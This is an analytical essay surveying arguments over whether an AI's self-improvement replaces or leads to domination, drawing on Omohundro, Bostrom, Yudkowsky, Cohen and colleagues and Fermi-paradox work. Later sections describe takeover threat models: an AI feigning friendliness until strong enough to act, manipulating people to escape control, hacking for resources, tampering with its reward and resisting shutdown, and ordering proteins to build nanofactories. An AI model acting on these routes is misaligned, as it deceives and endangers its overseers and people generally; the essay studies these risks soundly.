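# Self-improvement and mastery of one's own cognition as a substitute for external power

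## Better thinking and more control as two ways to reach a goal

An agent can usually get closer to a goal in two ways. It can think better, by improving its methods, knowledge or efficiency, or it can control more of the world, such as machines, energy, money, land and the behaviour of other agents. The relation between the two matters particularly for artificial intelligence, because a machine that meets its goals by thinking better might have little reason to take anything from others, but might also become much more capable of doing so.

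*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search, though a better search algorithm would also help it find a proof.

Suppose a program is searching for a proof that is 20 steps long, with 10 possible moves at each step. There are 10^20 sequences of moves, and a computer that checks a billion of them a second needs about 3,170 years to try them all. A second computer halves the time. Now suppose the program finds a way to rule out half the moves at every step. The number of sequences drops to 5^20, or about 95 trillion, and the original computer can try them all in about 26.5 hours. Matching that speed with hardware alone would take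 about a million computers. The example favours the better algorithm because it assumes that such a shortcut exists and that the program can find it. Neither is guaranteed, whereas more computers can be bought.

The comparison covers only which route yields more for a given effort. It doesn't settle whether better thinking makes control more or less valuable. Once the program has its shortcut, for example, it might have more use for extra computers, or less. An agent could gain far more from thinking than from acquiring things, and yet each gain could give it a stronger reason to acquire things than it had before.

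### Where the line between inward and outward runs

*Inward improvement* means a gain in an agent's algorithms, knowledge or efficiency that does not change what it controls outside itself. *External power* means control over things outside the agent, such as hardware, energy, money, territory, or the actions of other agents. *Domination* is external power over other agents who do not consent to it or cannot end it.

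Hardware counts as external under these definitions even when the agent runs on it, though people don't think of their brains as possessions. The distinction is meant to identify when agents have cause to fight, and they could fight over hardware because it is scarce. An agent can discover a search algorithm without depriving anyone, but a computer working on a proof can't spend the same hours on someone's weather forecast. An agent that acquires the computer therefore leaves less for everyone else, at least until someone builds another.

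The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, divides the ways an AI could enhance its capability into better hardware, better software and a better world model. Better software, by which he means better learning algorithms and overall architecture, is inward improvement. His category of better hardware includes both inward improvement, through better use of the sensors and processors the system already has, and external power, through the acquisition of more. He also argues that an AI seeking better hardware would want to preserve itself, because a shutdown would be the worst possible loss of hardware.

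The world model is harder to classify, because knowledge is internal by definition but getting it may require acting on the world. A theorem prover can learn a good deal by working out the consequences of what it has in memory, but an agent that needs to know the mass of a particle has to obtain an accelerator or persuade the people who run one to help. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists trading, spying, breaking in and better sensors as ways systems would gather information. All four involve acting on the world, and spying and breaking in harm others.

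Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar but slightly different distinction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He argues that a system that buys more memory of a type it already has will run better but will not get better at improving itself, which recursive self-improvement requires. For that, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. Even this case is partly inward and partly outward, because the new design is knowledge and the chips that embody it are external power.

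One can also drop the distinction between better thinking and more control. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, an agent's resources can include techniques for converting some resources into others, alongside energy and matter. This suits their purpose, which is to prove when an agent will gather resources at all. The model is less suited to asking whether one kind of gain can substitute for the other, because it counts both as resources.

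It helps to consider what an agent controls afterwards separately from what it needed along the way. An astronomer who borrows a telescope, works out a comet's orbit and returns the telescope ends up with only knowledge, but could not have got it by thought alone. Many gains in knowledge likewise took both thought and some control over outside resources, and anyone who hopes that thinking could do without control has to account for them.

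### Two entries on the same list

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with its final goal, not for its own sake. Money is an instrumental goal for most people. Computers and search algorithms are instrumental goals for the theorem prover, since it pursues them only because they help it find proofs.

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that almost any final goal generates the same few instrumental ones, whether the agent seeks money, peace, happiness or theorems. Everything an agent does uses up space, time, matter and energy, and with more of these it can do more of whatever it does. From this he derived four "drives", by which he meant tendencies that a system will follow unless its goals give it a reason not to:

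- efficiency, or getting more out of the same resources;
- self-preservation;
- acquisition of further resources;
- creativity, or the search for new ways to raise its utility.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, discusses both self-improvement and external power. It begins with self-improvement and ends with resource acquisition, but this order follows the steps of the argument and doesn't rank the two. Omohundro says acquisition is the source of most of the frightening scenarios, but he is describing the danger to people. He doesn't say that an agent gains more from acquisition than from efficiency.

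Omohundro's favourite illustration was a chess-playing robot. In the 2013 version, the robot breaks into computers and robs banks as examples of resource acquisition, and improves its chess search algorithms as an example of efficiency. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a summary of this literature, combines the two in its account of creativity, where an AI seeks both more computing power for raw search and better search algorithms. The theorem prover faces the same choice, which the summary does not resolve.

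Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Technological perfection includes algorithms that let a software agent's mental functions run faster on given hardware, so two of the five include improvements to the agent's own cognition. He says the value of intelligence depends on the agent's situation (for example, an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own), but he does not rank intelligence against resources.

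The lists lack a ranking because the arguments behind them concern the direction of an effect, not its size. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, extra resources never hurt, since they can only widen the agent's freedom of action, and they have positive value whenever the agent's best plan includes an action that requires them. Another computer therefore has positive or zero value to the prover, but a proof of this kind doesn't show whether it is worth more than an afternoon spent on the search algorithm.

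### How much of each

Omohundro did, however, offer a rule for weighing one use of resources against another. It uses the economic concept of *marginal value*, or how much one more unit of something helps the agent achieve its goal. In a cold house, the first load of firewood keeps the pipes from freezing, while the fifth slightly warms a spare bedroom. The marginal value of firewood falls as the woodpile grows, and most resources usually follow the same pattern.

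Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, introduced the rule with two programs that share a fixed amount of memory, S. Each runs faster with more memory, but by less and less. Write T₁(s₁) for the running time of the first program when it has s₁ units of memory, and T₂(s₂) for that of the second, with s₁ + s₂ = S. To minimise the total T₁(s₁) + T₂(S − s₁), take the derivative with respect to s₁ and set it to zero. This gives

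T₁′(s₁) = T₂′(s₂),

so that at the best split one more unit of memory would save the same amount of time in either program. The reasoning does not really need calculus. If another megabyte would save three seconds in one program, and its removal would cost the other program one second, then moving it saves two seconds. Further moves keep paying until the two figures meet.

The same argument covers any resource that an agent can divide among uses. Omohundro's Resource Balance Principle is that, at the optimum, the marginal increase in expected utility should be the same for every module in the system. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities.) He applied it to the relative sizes of hearts and lungs, the number of processors in a machine and the budgets of corporations. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial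 Intelligence* (2007), he called it "a universal principle". Two of the applications in his Stanford talk concern a system's own thinking: how much time it should spend on proving different theorems, and how much it should spend on running its code versus thinking about how best to run it. The second seems to lead to an infinite regress, in which the system thinks about how long to think about thinking. Omohundro replied that the regress stops because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further thought.

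The theorem prover can use this principle to decide how much time to spend improving its search algorithm and how much to spend earning money for computers. It should spend each hour on whichever adds more to its chance of finding a proof, until another hour on either would add the same. There is also a reason to start on the algorithm early. Omohundro notes that a system spends resources on an efficiency improvement only once, when it discovers and installs it, and then benefits for the rest of its lifetime.

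The rule identifies the best split only if returns diminish on both sides. If each discovery made the next one easier, the point of equal marginal value could be the worst split, and the prover would do better to put all its hours into one activity. Even with diminishing returns, the right amount of one activity may be zero. If the first hour spent obtaining other people's computers is worth less than the last hour spent on the algorithm, the prover should spend all its hours on the algorithm. An agent also has to estimate these values in advance, which is hard for research because the value depends on discoveries it has not yet made. Yampolskiy adds that shifting resources among a system's parts may well improve its performance, but is unlikely to produce a fundamentally more capable algorithm.

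Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if having more of one lowers the marginal value of the other, and *complements* if it raises it. In the cold house, insulation and firewood are substitutes, because once the insulation keeps the rooms warm, another load of wood adds little. A stove and firewood are complements, because wood heats a house far better when burned in a stove.

Better thinking can make additional computers either useless or more valuable, depending on the goal, as the invented figures from the proof search show. Suppose the prover has one conjecture to settle within a year. With the old algorithm it needs about 3,170 computers to be certain of success, and with one fewer it might fail. With the shortcut, one computer finishes on the second day, so the prover has no use for the others. If the goal is instead to prove as many conjectures of this kind as possible, the shortcut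 makes each additional computer a million times more productive, raising its output from one proof every 3,170 years to about 330 a year.

There are three competing views: that self-improvement can replace power over others, that it leads to domination, and that an AI would hold back from building anything stronger than itself. Which is right depends on four disputed questions: whether better thinking makes outside resources more or less valuable, whether self-improvement can continue on fixed resources, whether greater ability makes domination easier faster than it makes it pointless, and what current AI systems do when they can improve themselves or seek external power.

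## The view that self-improvement can replace power over others

If better thinking made the outside world less valuable to an agent, an agent that improved enough would have little reason to dominate anyone. Arguments for this view come from decision theory, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, seventeenth-century ethics and the theory of reinforcement learning, fields that rarely draw on one another. The most modest claim is only that a more efficient agent needs fewer resources to do a fixed job, and the most extreme is that an agent could satisfy itself completely by controlling its own inputs.

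### Goals that an agent can finish

A *satiable goal* is one that an agent can fully meet, or nearly so, with a limited amount of resources. The theorem prover with one conjecture to settle within a year has such a goal, so once it found its shortcut, it had no use for extra computers. If a job takes W units of work and the agent gets e units of work from each unit of resources, it needs W/e units of resources, so doubling its efficiency halves its needs. Once W/e falls below what the agent already has, it gains nothing by taking more, and inward improvement has completely replaced external power.

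Many of the jobs people give to machines are like this. Someone who asks for a train ticket wants one ticket, not as many as possible. The argument assumes that the agent's goal doesn't depend on how early it finishes, because a prover whose goal is to finish as soon as possible can still use a second computer to halve the time.

Bostrom replied in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent may never be sure it has finished. He imagined one whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend more resources repeatedly checking that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking, and keep acquiring the means to check, as long as it has no better use for its efforts.

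Suppose the prover believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its proof contains an error, and that each independent check would catch nine errors out of ten. One clean check lowers the chance to about one in 10,000, and ten lower it to about one in 10 trillion. No number of checks lowers it to zero, so if running more checks has no downside, the prover could use every computer on Earth to keep checking.

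If checking uses up something the prover values, it soon stops. If each check is as bad for the prover as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the first three checks are worth doing and the fourth is not. Better thinking helps here too, because a prover whose checks catch 99 errors out of 100 stops after two. So the certainty reply is only as strong as its assumption that the agent can get more resources without giving up anything it cares about. That assumption is most plausible for an agent with a single goal that can take things from people too weak to resist. An agent that has other uses for its time, or that would be worse off for making enemies, gains little by removing its last bit of doubt.

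A designer might instead build an agent that is satisfied with any plan that has, say, a 99% chance of success. Such an agent has no reason to keep checking once it reaches that threshold, but it also has no reason to limit the resources it uses. Running one check and seizing a data centre to run a billion would both meet the threshold, so an agent indifferent between them might choose either.

Some small goals also have no end date. An agent that must keep one painting safe forever has a modest task on any given day, but fire, theft and war will always threaten the painting, and more control over its surroundings would reduce each risk. Efficiency removes the motive for power only if the goal is limited in duration and required certainty as well as in quantity.

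### Civilisations that turn inward

The most detailed accounts of agents that prefer improvement to expansion concern whole civilisations. They were written to explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle that the universe is old and large enough for other civilisations to have spread widely, yet nobody sees any sign of them. One possible explanation is that advanced civilisations find something better to do than spread.

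The futurist John Smart proposed an explanation of this kind in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). Biological development leads genetically identical twins to similar adult forms, and Smart suggests that a comparable process leads every sufficiently advanced civilisation into "inner space". *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) describes this as a move into ever smaller, denser and more local domains, with a growing capacity for simulation. At the physical limit, the civilisation would inhabit something like a black hole. Smart speculates that it might meet the others that had made the same journey there and compare knowledge with them.

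There are physical reasons for a mind to stay compact, even if one doesn't accept this destination. No signal travels faster than light, so the distant parts of a mind have to wait for one another, and the faster the mind runs, the longer the wait feels. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a human, this would feel like about 12 hours. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun, a little over four light years away, would feel like it took more than four million years. Such a mind gains speed by packing its parts closely together. It could still use a distant star for fuel, but not as an extension of its own thinking.

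The astronomer Milan Ćirković developed a related argument, first with Robert Bradbury in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* and then alone. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts two models of an advanced civilisation. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star and uses the resources of a large volume of space. The "city-state" stays compact and concentrates on optimising what it does, above all its computation, because delay, limited bandwidth and noise would make it less efficient if it grew beyond a certain size.

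Ćirković offers several reasons to expect city-states. The first is that living things fill every available niche because natural selection favoured those that did, but a civilisation of robots or uploaded minds would have no genes to pass on. He finds it inconsistent to explain human ambition by evolution but assume it will outlast biology. He also argues that a community that wants to shape its surroundings will do better in a digital environment, which it can alter without limit, than in a physical one.

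His other reasons are practical. Molecular nanotechnology would let a civilisation get far more out of the matter it already has. It could stay even after its sun died, since nuclear fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of a stellar remnant, such as a white dwarf or black hole, holds at least ten times more. Conquest takes far more resources when the territory already has owners who fight back. An empire also needs large armed forces, which its rulers can turn on its own citizens.

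The argument from motive has two weaknesses. First, it removes reproduction as a final goal, but Omohundro's case for acquiring resources never depended on reproduction, because a robot without genes still needs matter and energy for whatever goals it has. Second, selection doesn't require genes. If minds can copy themselves easily, those that choose to do so and spread will soon outnumber those that don't.

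A city-state is also compact only by astronomical standards. Ćirković defines advanced civilisations as those that use all the energy of their home planetary system, and he allows that a city-state might also bring back resources from neighbouring systems. It would also use a network of probes to watch the rest of the galaxy for research and safety. This is reassuring for inhabitants of distant stars, but not for anyone who shares the city-state's planetary system and wants some of the same energy.

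Observation does little to settle the matter. Ćirković reads the absence of visible galactic empires as weak support for city-states but says that the astronomical argument is not conclusive in itself. Astronomers would also see no empires if intelligent life were extremely rare or if, as he has proposed elsewhere, galaxies had not yet existed long enough for an empire to form. His review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) adds Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum's proposal that large-scale expansion is unsustainable. Their civilisations also end up compact, but because they cannot expand. Inward improvement would then be what remained after expansion failed, rather than a substitute they preferred.

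The historical evidence is also weak. Ćirković counts about two dozen empires in human history against innumerable city-states, but calls this the weakest of his arguments, and one of those city-states, Athens, acquired an empire. Smart concedes that little science exists to prove or disprove his beliefs about advanced intelligence. In a comment on his essay, a reader, Alex, doubted that machines would develop as Smart expects and thought they might continue the single-minded maximising of present-day corporations. Smart's optimism depends partly on a separate claim that complex networks become more ethical as they grow. If so, they would spare others out of concern for them, even if they could still use what those others own.

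### One expansionist is enough

Even if nearly every advanced civilisation turns inward, the few that don't could still spread widely. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that humanity could probably begin colonising other galaxies in the foreseeable future, and that civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now using similar methods. If the silence is explained by a preference for staying at home, all of those civilisations must share it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a single unusual civilisation, or a single group within one, is enough to undermine such an explanation. Some might expand irrationally even if staying at home were the rational choice for everyone.

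This objection weakens the explanation of the silence more than it weakens the claim about motives. A thousand civilisations can be right to stay at home whatever the next one does. But if the next one arrives with the resources of a galaxy, their refined algorithms may not protect them. A civilisation that foresees this has a reason to seek external power, even though it wants nothing else that such power could provide.

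Two proposed solutions would have the inward-looking civilisations restrain the others. Ćirković cites a scenario by the spaceflight writer Bob Parkinson in which efficient city-states contain would-be empire-builders. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations could enforce common behaviour on their own members and on younger civilisations within their reach. Either might work, but both consist of controlling what other agents do, which is domination if those agents don't consent. Under either solution, turning inward would be safe because someone had kept enough power to police the rest.

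The accelerating expansion of the universe may eventually provide a gentler defence. Sandberg and colleagues note that it will separate clusters of galaxies until none can reach another, which takes about 120 billion years for a typical cluster. A civilisation that wanted only to be left alone would value this separation, but it would still have to survive until then and get along with any neighbours inside its own cluster.

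### Waiting for a colder universe

That 2017 paper is mainly about the aestivation hypothesis, which holds that we may see no aliens because they are dormant, waiting for the universe to cool. The name comes from the biological term for sleeping through a hot summer. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the temperature of the surroundings, so the same energy allows more computation in a colder universe. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that energy saved until the background reaches its lowest temperature, in about 1.4 trillion years, could support up to 10^30 times as much computation as it could today. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore store its energy and sleep until then.

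At first sight, this strongly supports substitution, because waiting requires no territory. On the paper's figures, the observable universe has the mass of about 10^28 Earths. If waiting increases the computation possible per unit of energy by a factor of 10^30, one Earth's worth of mass-energy used late would yield about 100 times as much computation as the whole observable universe used now.

But the same gain applies to every other planet the civilisation might acquire. If its goal has no upper limit, waiting makes each captured planet worth up to 10^30 times as much, which gives it more reason to capture them. This is why Sandberg and colleagues have their civilisations expand first and sleep afterwards. They note in a footnote that civilisations with bounded utility functions might stay at home, since what they have would eventually satisfy them, but that this is risky because expansive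 civilisations may be around. Likewise, how much the theorem prover would gain from extra computers depended on whether its list of conjectures had an end.

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) rejects even the case for waiting. Any computer makes occasional errors, and correcting them leaves random bits that it has to erase. The aestivation argument assumes that the resulting entropy, or disorder, has to go into the cosmic background radiation, so that erasing bits takes less energy when the background is colder. But today's universe is full of matter that can also absorb entropy. A civilisation can run an engine between a hot body and a cold one, and use the work to move entropy from its memory into the cold body, until the two reach the same temperature. This process doesn't depend on the temperature of the background,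 so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for it to cool.

On this analysis, a civilisation has no reason to wait before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and run all of it down. It could even build exhausted matter into insulated containers, trap some of the cold background radiation inside and use the containers as new cold bodies. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an additional incentive to take control of as much of it as possible, including the inert parts. They say this holds for any activity that uses up order, including galaxy-sized art projects. Their model leaves out features of an expanding universe that could undo both their argument and the one they criticise, so the dispute over waiting remains open. But the two papers agree that a civilisation whose goal has no ceiling should expand.

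### A good that sharing does not use up

An agent could also have no quarrel with others because it wants something it can get without taking it from them. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argued along these lines in Part IV of his *Ethics* (1677). He held that people come into conflict so far as passions govern them, as when two people love a thing that only one of them can have. So far as they live by reason, they strive only to understand. The mind's highest good is knowledge of God, by which Spinoza meant nature as a whole, and everyone can possess this good equally. People who live by reason will therefore want for others the good they seek for themselves. He added that nothing is more useful to a person than another person who lives by reason.

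Economists call knowledge a *non-rival* good because one person's use of it, such as reading a proof, doesn't leave less for others. Two theorem provers that want to know whether a conjecture is true have no reason to fight over the answer, and each benefits if the other finds it first and publishes it. For such agents, self-improvement both reduces the value of dominating others and makes others' independent success directly useful, so an agent that crippled its neighbours would destroy a source of knowledge.

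But acquiring knowledge takes scarce resources, even when the knowledge itself can be shared freely. Two astronomers may be glad to share all their results and still compete for the same clear night on the same telescope, because one wants to study a comet and the other a distant galaxy. The desire to understand also has no obvious limit. An agent that valued only understanding could use any amount of matter for instruments or memory, and it might decide that the materials in a city would be better used that way. Cooperation would reduce this conflict, since the astronomers can agree on a schedule, but it would not remove the conflict if one of them thought they could use every hour of every night better than anyone else.

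A second difficulty comes from Spinoza himself. His argument depends on the parties having a common nature. In a note to the same part of the *Ethics*, he says that people may use animals as they please because animals differ from us in nature, though he does not deny that they feel. A mind that differed from ours as much as ours differs from a horse's could accept his reasoning and conclude that it may use humans as it pleases. The argument gives similar and similarly capable minds a reason for peace, but we can infer little from it about how a much stronger mind would treat a weaker and different one.

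### Agents that control their own reward

The extreme case of replacing external power with control over one's own mind is an agent that can satisfy itself directly. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act so as to maximise a numerical signal, its reward. If it could set that number itself, it would seem to need nothing else. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach claimed that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. He called this the "Lebowski theorem", after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The word "theorem" is a joke, as Bach gave no proof, but if the claim is right, a sufficiently capable machine would hack its own reward rather than seek power over others.

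Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave the idea a formal treatment in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They considered idealised agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They compared four kinds of agent:

- A reinforcement learner, which maximises reward, would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward.
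- A goal-seeker, which tries to reach a particular result, would show itself the evidence of having reached it.
- A prediction-seeker, which tries to predict its observations correctly, would feed itself observations that are trivial to predict.
- A knowledge-seeker, which tries to learn about its environment, would leave the box alone, because a stream of observations that it wrote itself would teach it nothing.

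The agent closest to Spinoza's ideal cannot withdraw into itself, because it has to keep dealing with the world to learn.

The argument also fails for an agent whose goal concerns the world rather than its own inputs. A prover that wants a proof to exist, and understands the delusion box, will foresee that using the box would make it believe there was a proof without producing one, which would be a failure by its present goal. Whether trained systems end up caring about their reward signal or about what the signal was supposed to measure is an empirical question, and the Lebowski theorem applies only to systems that care about the signal.

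Even an agent that cares only about its reward signal is still vulnerable to the world, because the world can interfere with it. Ring and Orseau also considered the case where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. They found that under reasonable conditions the reinforcement learner would then behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. It already gets as much reward as it can at each moment, so it can only gain by making this last longer.

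Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne drew the alarming conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 reporting how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent's experience is equally consistent with its reward being the number on the box or whatever number the camera sees. It can find out which by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward follows the card, the agent learns that it has been maximising the number the camera sees.

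From then on it wants the card to stay in place permanently. People might take the card away or turn off the power, or an asteroid might hit the building. The agent can reduce each of these risks by controlling more of its surroundings, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it could always use more energy to make the reward more secure. People need energy too, for growing food among other things, so the agent would compete with them and, if it were capable enough, win. An agent that wanted only a single number could therefore come to want the resources of the whole planet.

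This is Bostrom's certainty reply in a harsher setting. The maker of 32 paperclips might have stopped checking because it had something better to do. But the agent behind the card cares only about the reward, so it has no competing use for resources that would lead it to stop taking precautions.

The conclusion depends on assumptions that a designer might be able to break. Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent plans rationally over a long future, that it can test its hypotheses without giving up much, and that its actions are varied enough for a takeover to be possible. An agent that cared only about reward in the next few minutes would have little reason to build defences for next year. An agent with full command of its own mind could delete its concern for the future, but it would count the deletion as a loss because it would judge the change by the concern it has now.

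### Avoiding people instead of subduing them

Another argument is that even if an AI had goals that conflicted with ours and was able to subjugate us, it would not bother to do so. This argument draws on ecology and game theory. Powerful agents can subdue weaker ones that are in their way, but they can also cooperate with them, ignore them or go around them. Humans and jellyfish sometimes harm each other, and people could perhaps exterminate jellyfish with enough effort, but swimmers find it easier to move to another beach. Rival companies, and even rival gangs, usually do better by finding new markets than by trying to destroy each other, because a cornered opponent fights back.

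Greater ability makes it easier for an AI to subjugate people, but also to avoid them. An AI short of energy might design a better way of collecting it and never need our power stations. It might also find more ways to trade with us, because one obstacle to cooperation between species has been that they cannot talk to each other. On this argument, capability alone gives no reason to expect an AI to rule people, and self-improvement gives it more ways to get what it needs without ruling them.

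The point about effort is sound, but if ability makes both control and avoidance easier, it gives no reason to expect avoidance either. The outcome depends on which becomes easier faster. The comparison with jellyfish also understates an AI's reasons to seek control. An AI runs on hardware and electricity that people own, whereas swimmers need nothing that jellyfish have. People can also switch off an AI or build a rival, which gives it a motive to control them that swimmers don't have with jellyfish.

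Indifference can be as bad as hostility. People have driven many rainforest species to extinction by clearing land for farms, without wishing to harm them and often without knowing they existed. The great majority of relations between species are peaceful, but this is a poor guide to what happens when a much more capable species wants the same land, because that majority includes a vast number of pairs that never compete for anything.

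### What the view requires

For a single agent, self-improvement can replace power over others only if the agent wants a limited amount of something, for a limited time or with a limited degree of certainty. The agent must also already have the hardware and energy it needs, or be able to get them from willing partners. It must then be able to keep improving with those resources, and whether it can is a separate dispute about the limits of software and computation.

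Further control would rarely be worth exactly nothing to the agent, as the case of the 32 paperclips shows, so some drawback to taking it must outweigh the small gain. That drawback might be resistance from others, which matters less as the agent gets stronger relative to them, or it might be the agent's own concern for those it would be taking from. Once others can no longer resist the agent, only this concern can restrain it, and being efficient does not give the agent that concern.

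The agent must also be able to stay safe from others through distance, defence or agreement, without controlling them. This is the hardest condition to meet by thought alone, because it depends on what everyone else does. If the claim is about advanced agents in general, either all of them must meet these conditions or those that do must be able to stop those that don't.

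## The view that self-improvement leads to domination

An agent that improves its thinking gets more out of the resources it already has, but it also gets better at acquiring new ones. It can design better machines, make better plans and persuade people more effectively, all of which can bring in resources for further improvement. Those who expect self-improvement to lead to domination think this cycle could continue until the agent was far stronger than everyone else, and that most goals would then give it a reason to use its strength.

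Bostrom describes the cycle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the sixth chapter, he lists six abilities that would be particularly important to an AI that wanted to control the world:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind;
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
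- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money.

Bostrom calls these "superpowers", but only when the AI's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because if it were good enough at AI research it could give itself the others. Suppose the theorem prover has become so good at writing search programs that it writes one to find profitable trades on the stock market. It spends the profits on computers and uses them to look for an even better search program, which also improves its trading.

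The cycle can break wherever it depends on other people's cooperation. In the discussion below the guide, one reader worried about a trading AI that acquired a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would sooner close its stock markets for good than let one trader become so dominant. Money is useful only while others accept it, so the AI would have to stop getting richer while people still tolerated its wealth, or become strong enough that they could not take it away.

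In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. Eventually it does most of that work and develops any abilities it lacked. It then makes a long-term plan and pretends to be friendly while it prepares. It acts openly only when it is strong enough to do so, and it might begin by killing people to remove opposition. By then it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

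### When intelligence is worth having

Bostrom accepts that some agents may not want to become as intelligent as possible. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, store and process, so an agent with good advisers may prefer to have less of it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Even inconsistent beliefs may not be worth correcting. If a person's probabilities don't add up, a bookmaker can offer her bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss, though this matters little if she never bets.

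Intelligence could be enormously valuable to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage that let it shape the future as it liked. It would value better thinking largely for the control it gained, so self-improvement would be a means to domination rather than a substitute for it.

The benefit of being first also makes small improvements matter more. If two AIs are a month apart in a race for a decisive advantage, an improvement that saves the slower one five weeks could determine which of them controls the future. Saving five weeks would hardly matter to a theorem prover that has a year to settle one conjecture and already has a method that takes two days.

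Bostrom also considers whether a superintelligence without competitors might be content with enough computers to run its mind and some virtual reality, much like the inward-turning civilisations that Smart imagined. He thinks this is unlikely because advanced technology would make resources more useful and easier to obtain. Such technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, which would make them useful for almost any goal. Building and launching one self-reproducing space probe could be enough to start colonising much of the observable universe, if nobody lived there. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, or computers to work out how best to arrange the planet.

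This part of the argument mainly concerns an agent with no serious rivals. Bostrom says that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or that compete with others of similar power. His reasoning is therefore a better explanation of what a dominant agent would do with its position than of why a weaker agent would try to become dominant.

### Whether each improvement pays for the next

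The cycle could also gradually stop without anyone resisting it, if each improvement made the next one harder to find. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much each improvement to an AI's intelligence helps it improve further.

He explained the question using the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

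Suppose that an improvement of size 1 enables an AI to find another of size k, which leads to one of size k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total improvement can't exceed 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5, for example, the total is never more than twice the first improvement. With k = 1.1, the improvement the AI finds after 50 rounds is about 117 times as large as the first.

The speed of the process depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory in each round would improve much more slowly than one that could rewrite its own software in an afternoon, even if each round brought the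 same benefit.

Yudkowsky outlines three possibilities:

- **k is below 1.** In many search problems, effort has to grow exponentially for performance to grow steadily, so w units of work might bring a gain of log(w). With logarithms to base 10, an AI that puts in a million units gains 6. If it adds those 6 to its effort and tries again, it gains 6.0000026, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.
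- **k is slightly above 1.** AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
- **k is well above 1.** An AI that can reinvest its gains quickly soon leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky's case for rapid growth relies partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so cognitive gains do not seem to have become exponentially harder. Humans also never had the chance to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or larger brains, as an AI could. But this evidence is indirect, since it concerns how much natural selection was needed to improve brains, not how much research an AI would need to improve itself. Estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research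 are more direct evidence about k.

In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI first makes whatever quick improvements it can, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers. By the time it runs out of quick improvements, it can predict protein structures. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, builds molecular factories from the proteins, and uses the factories to make much faster processors.

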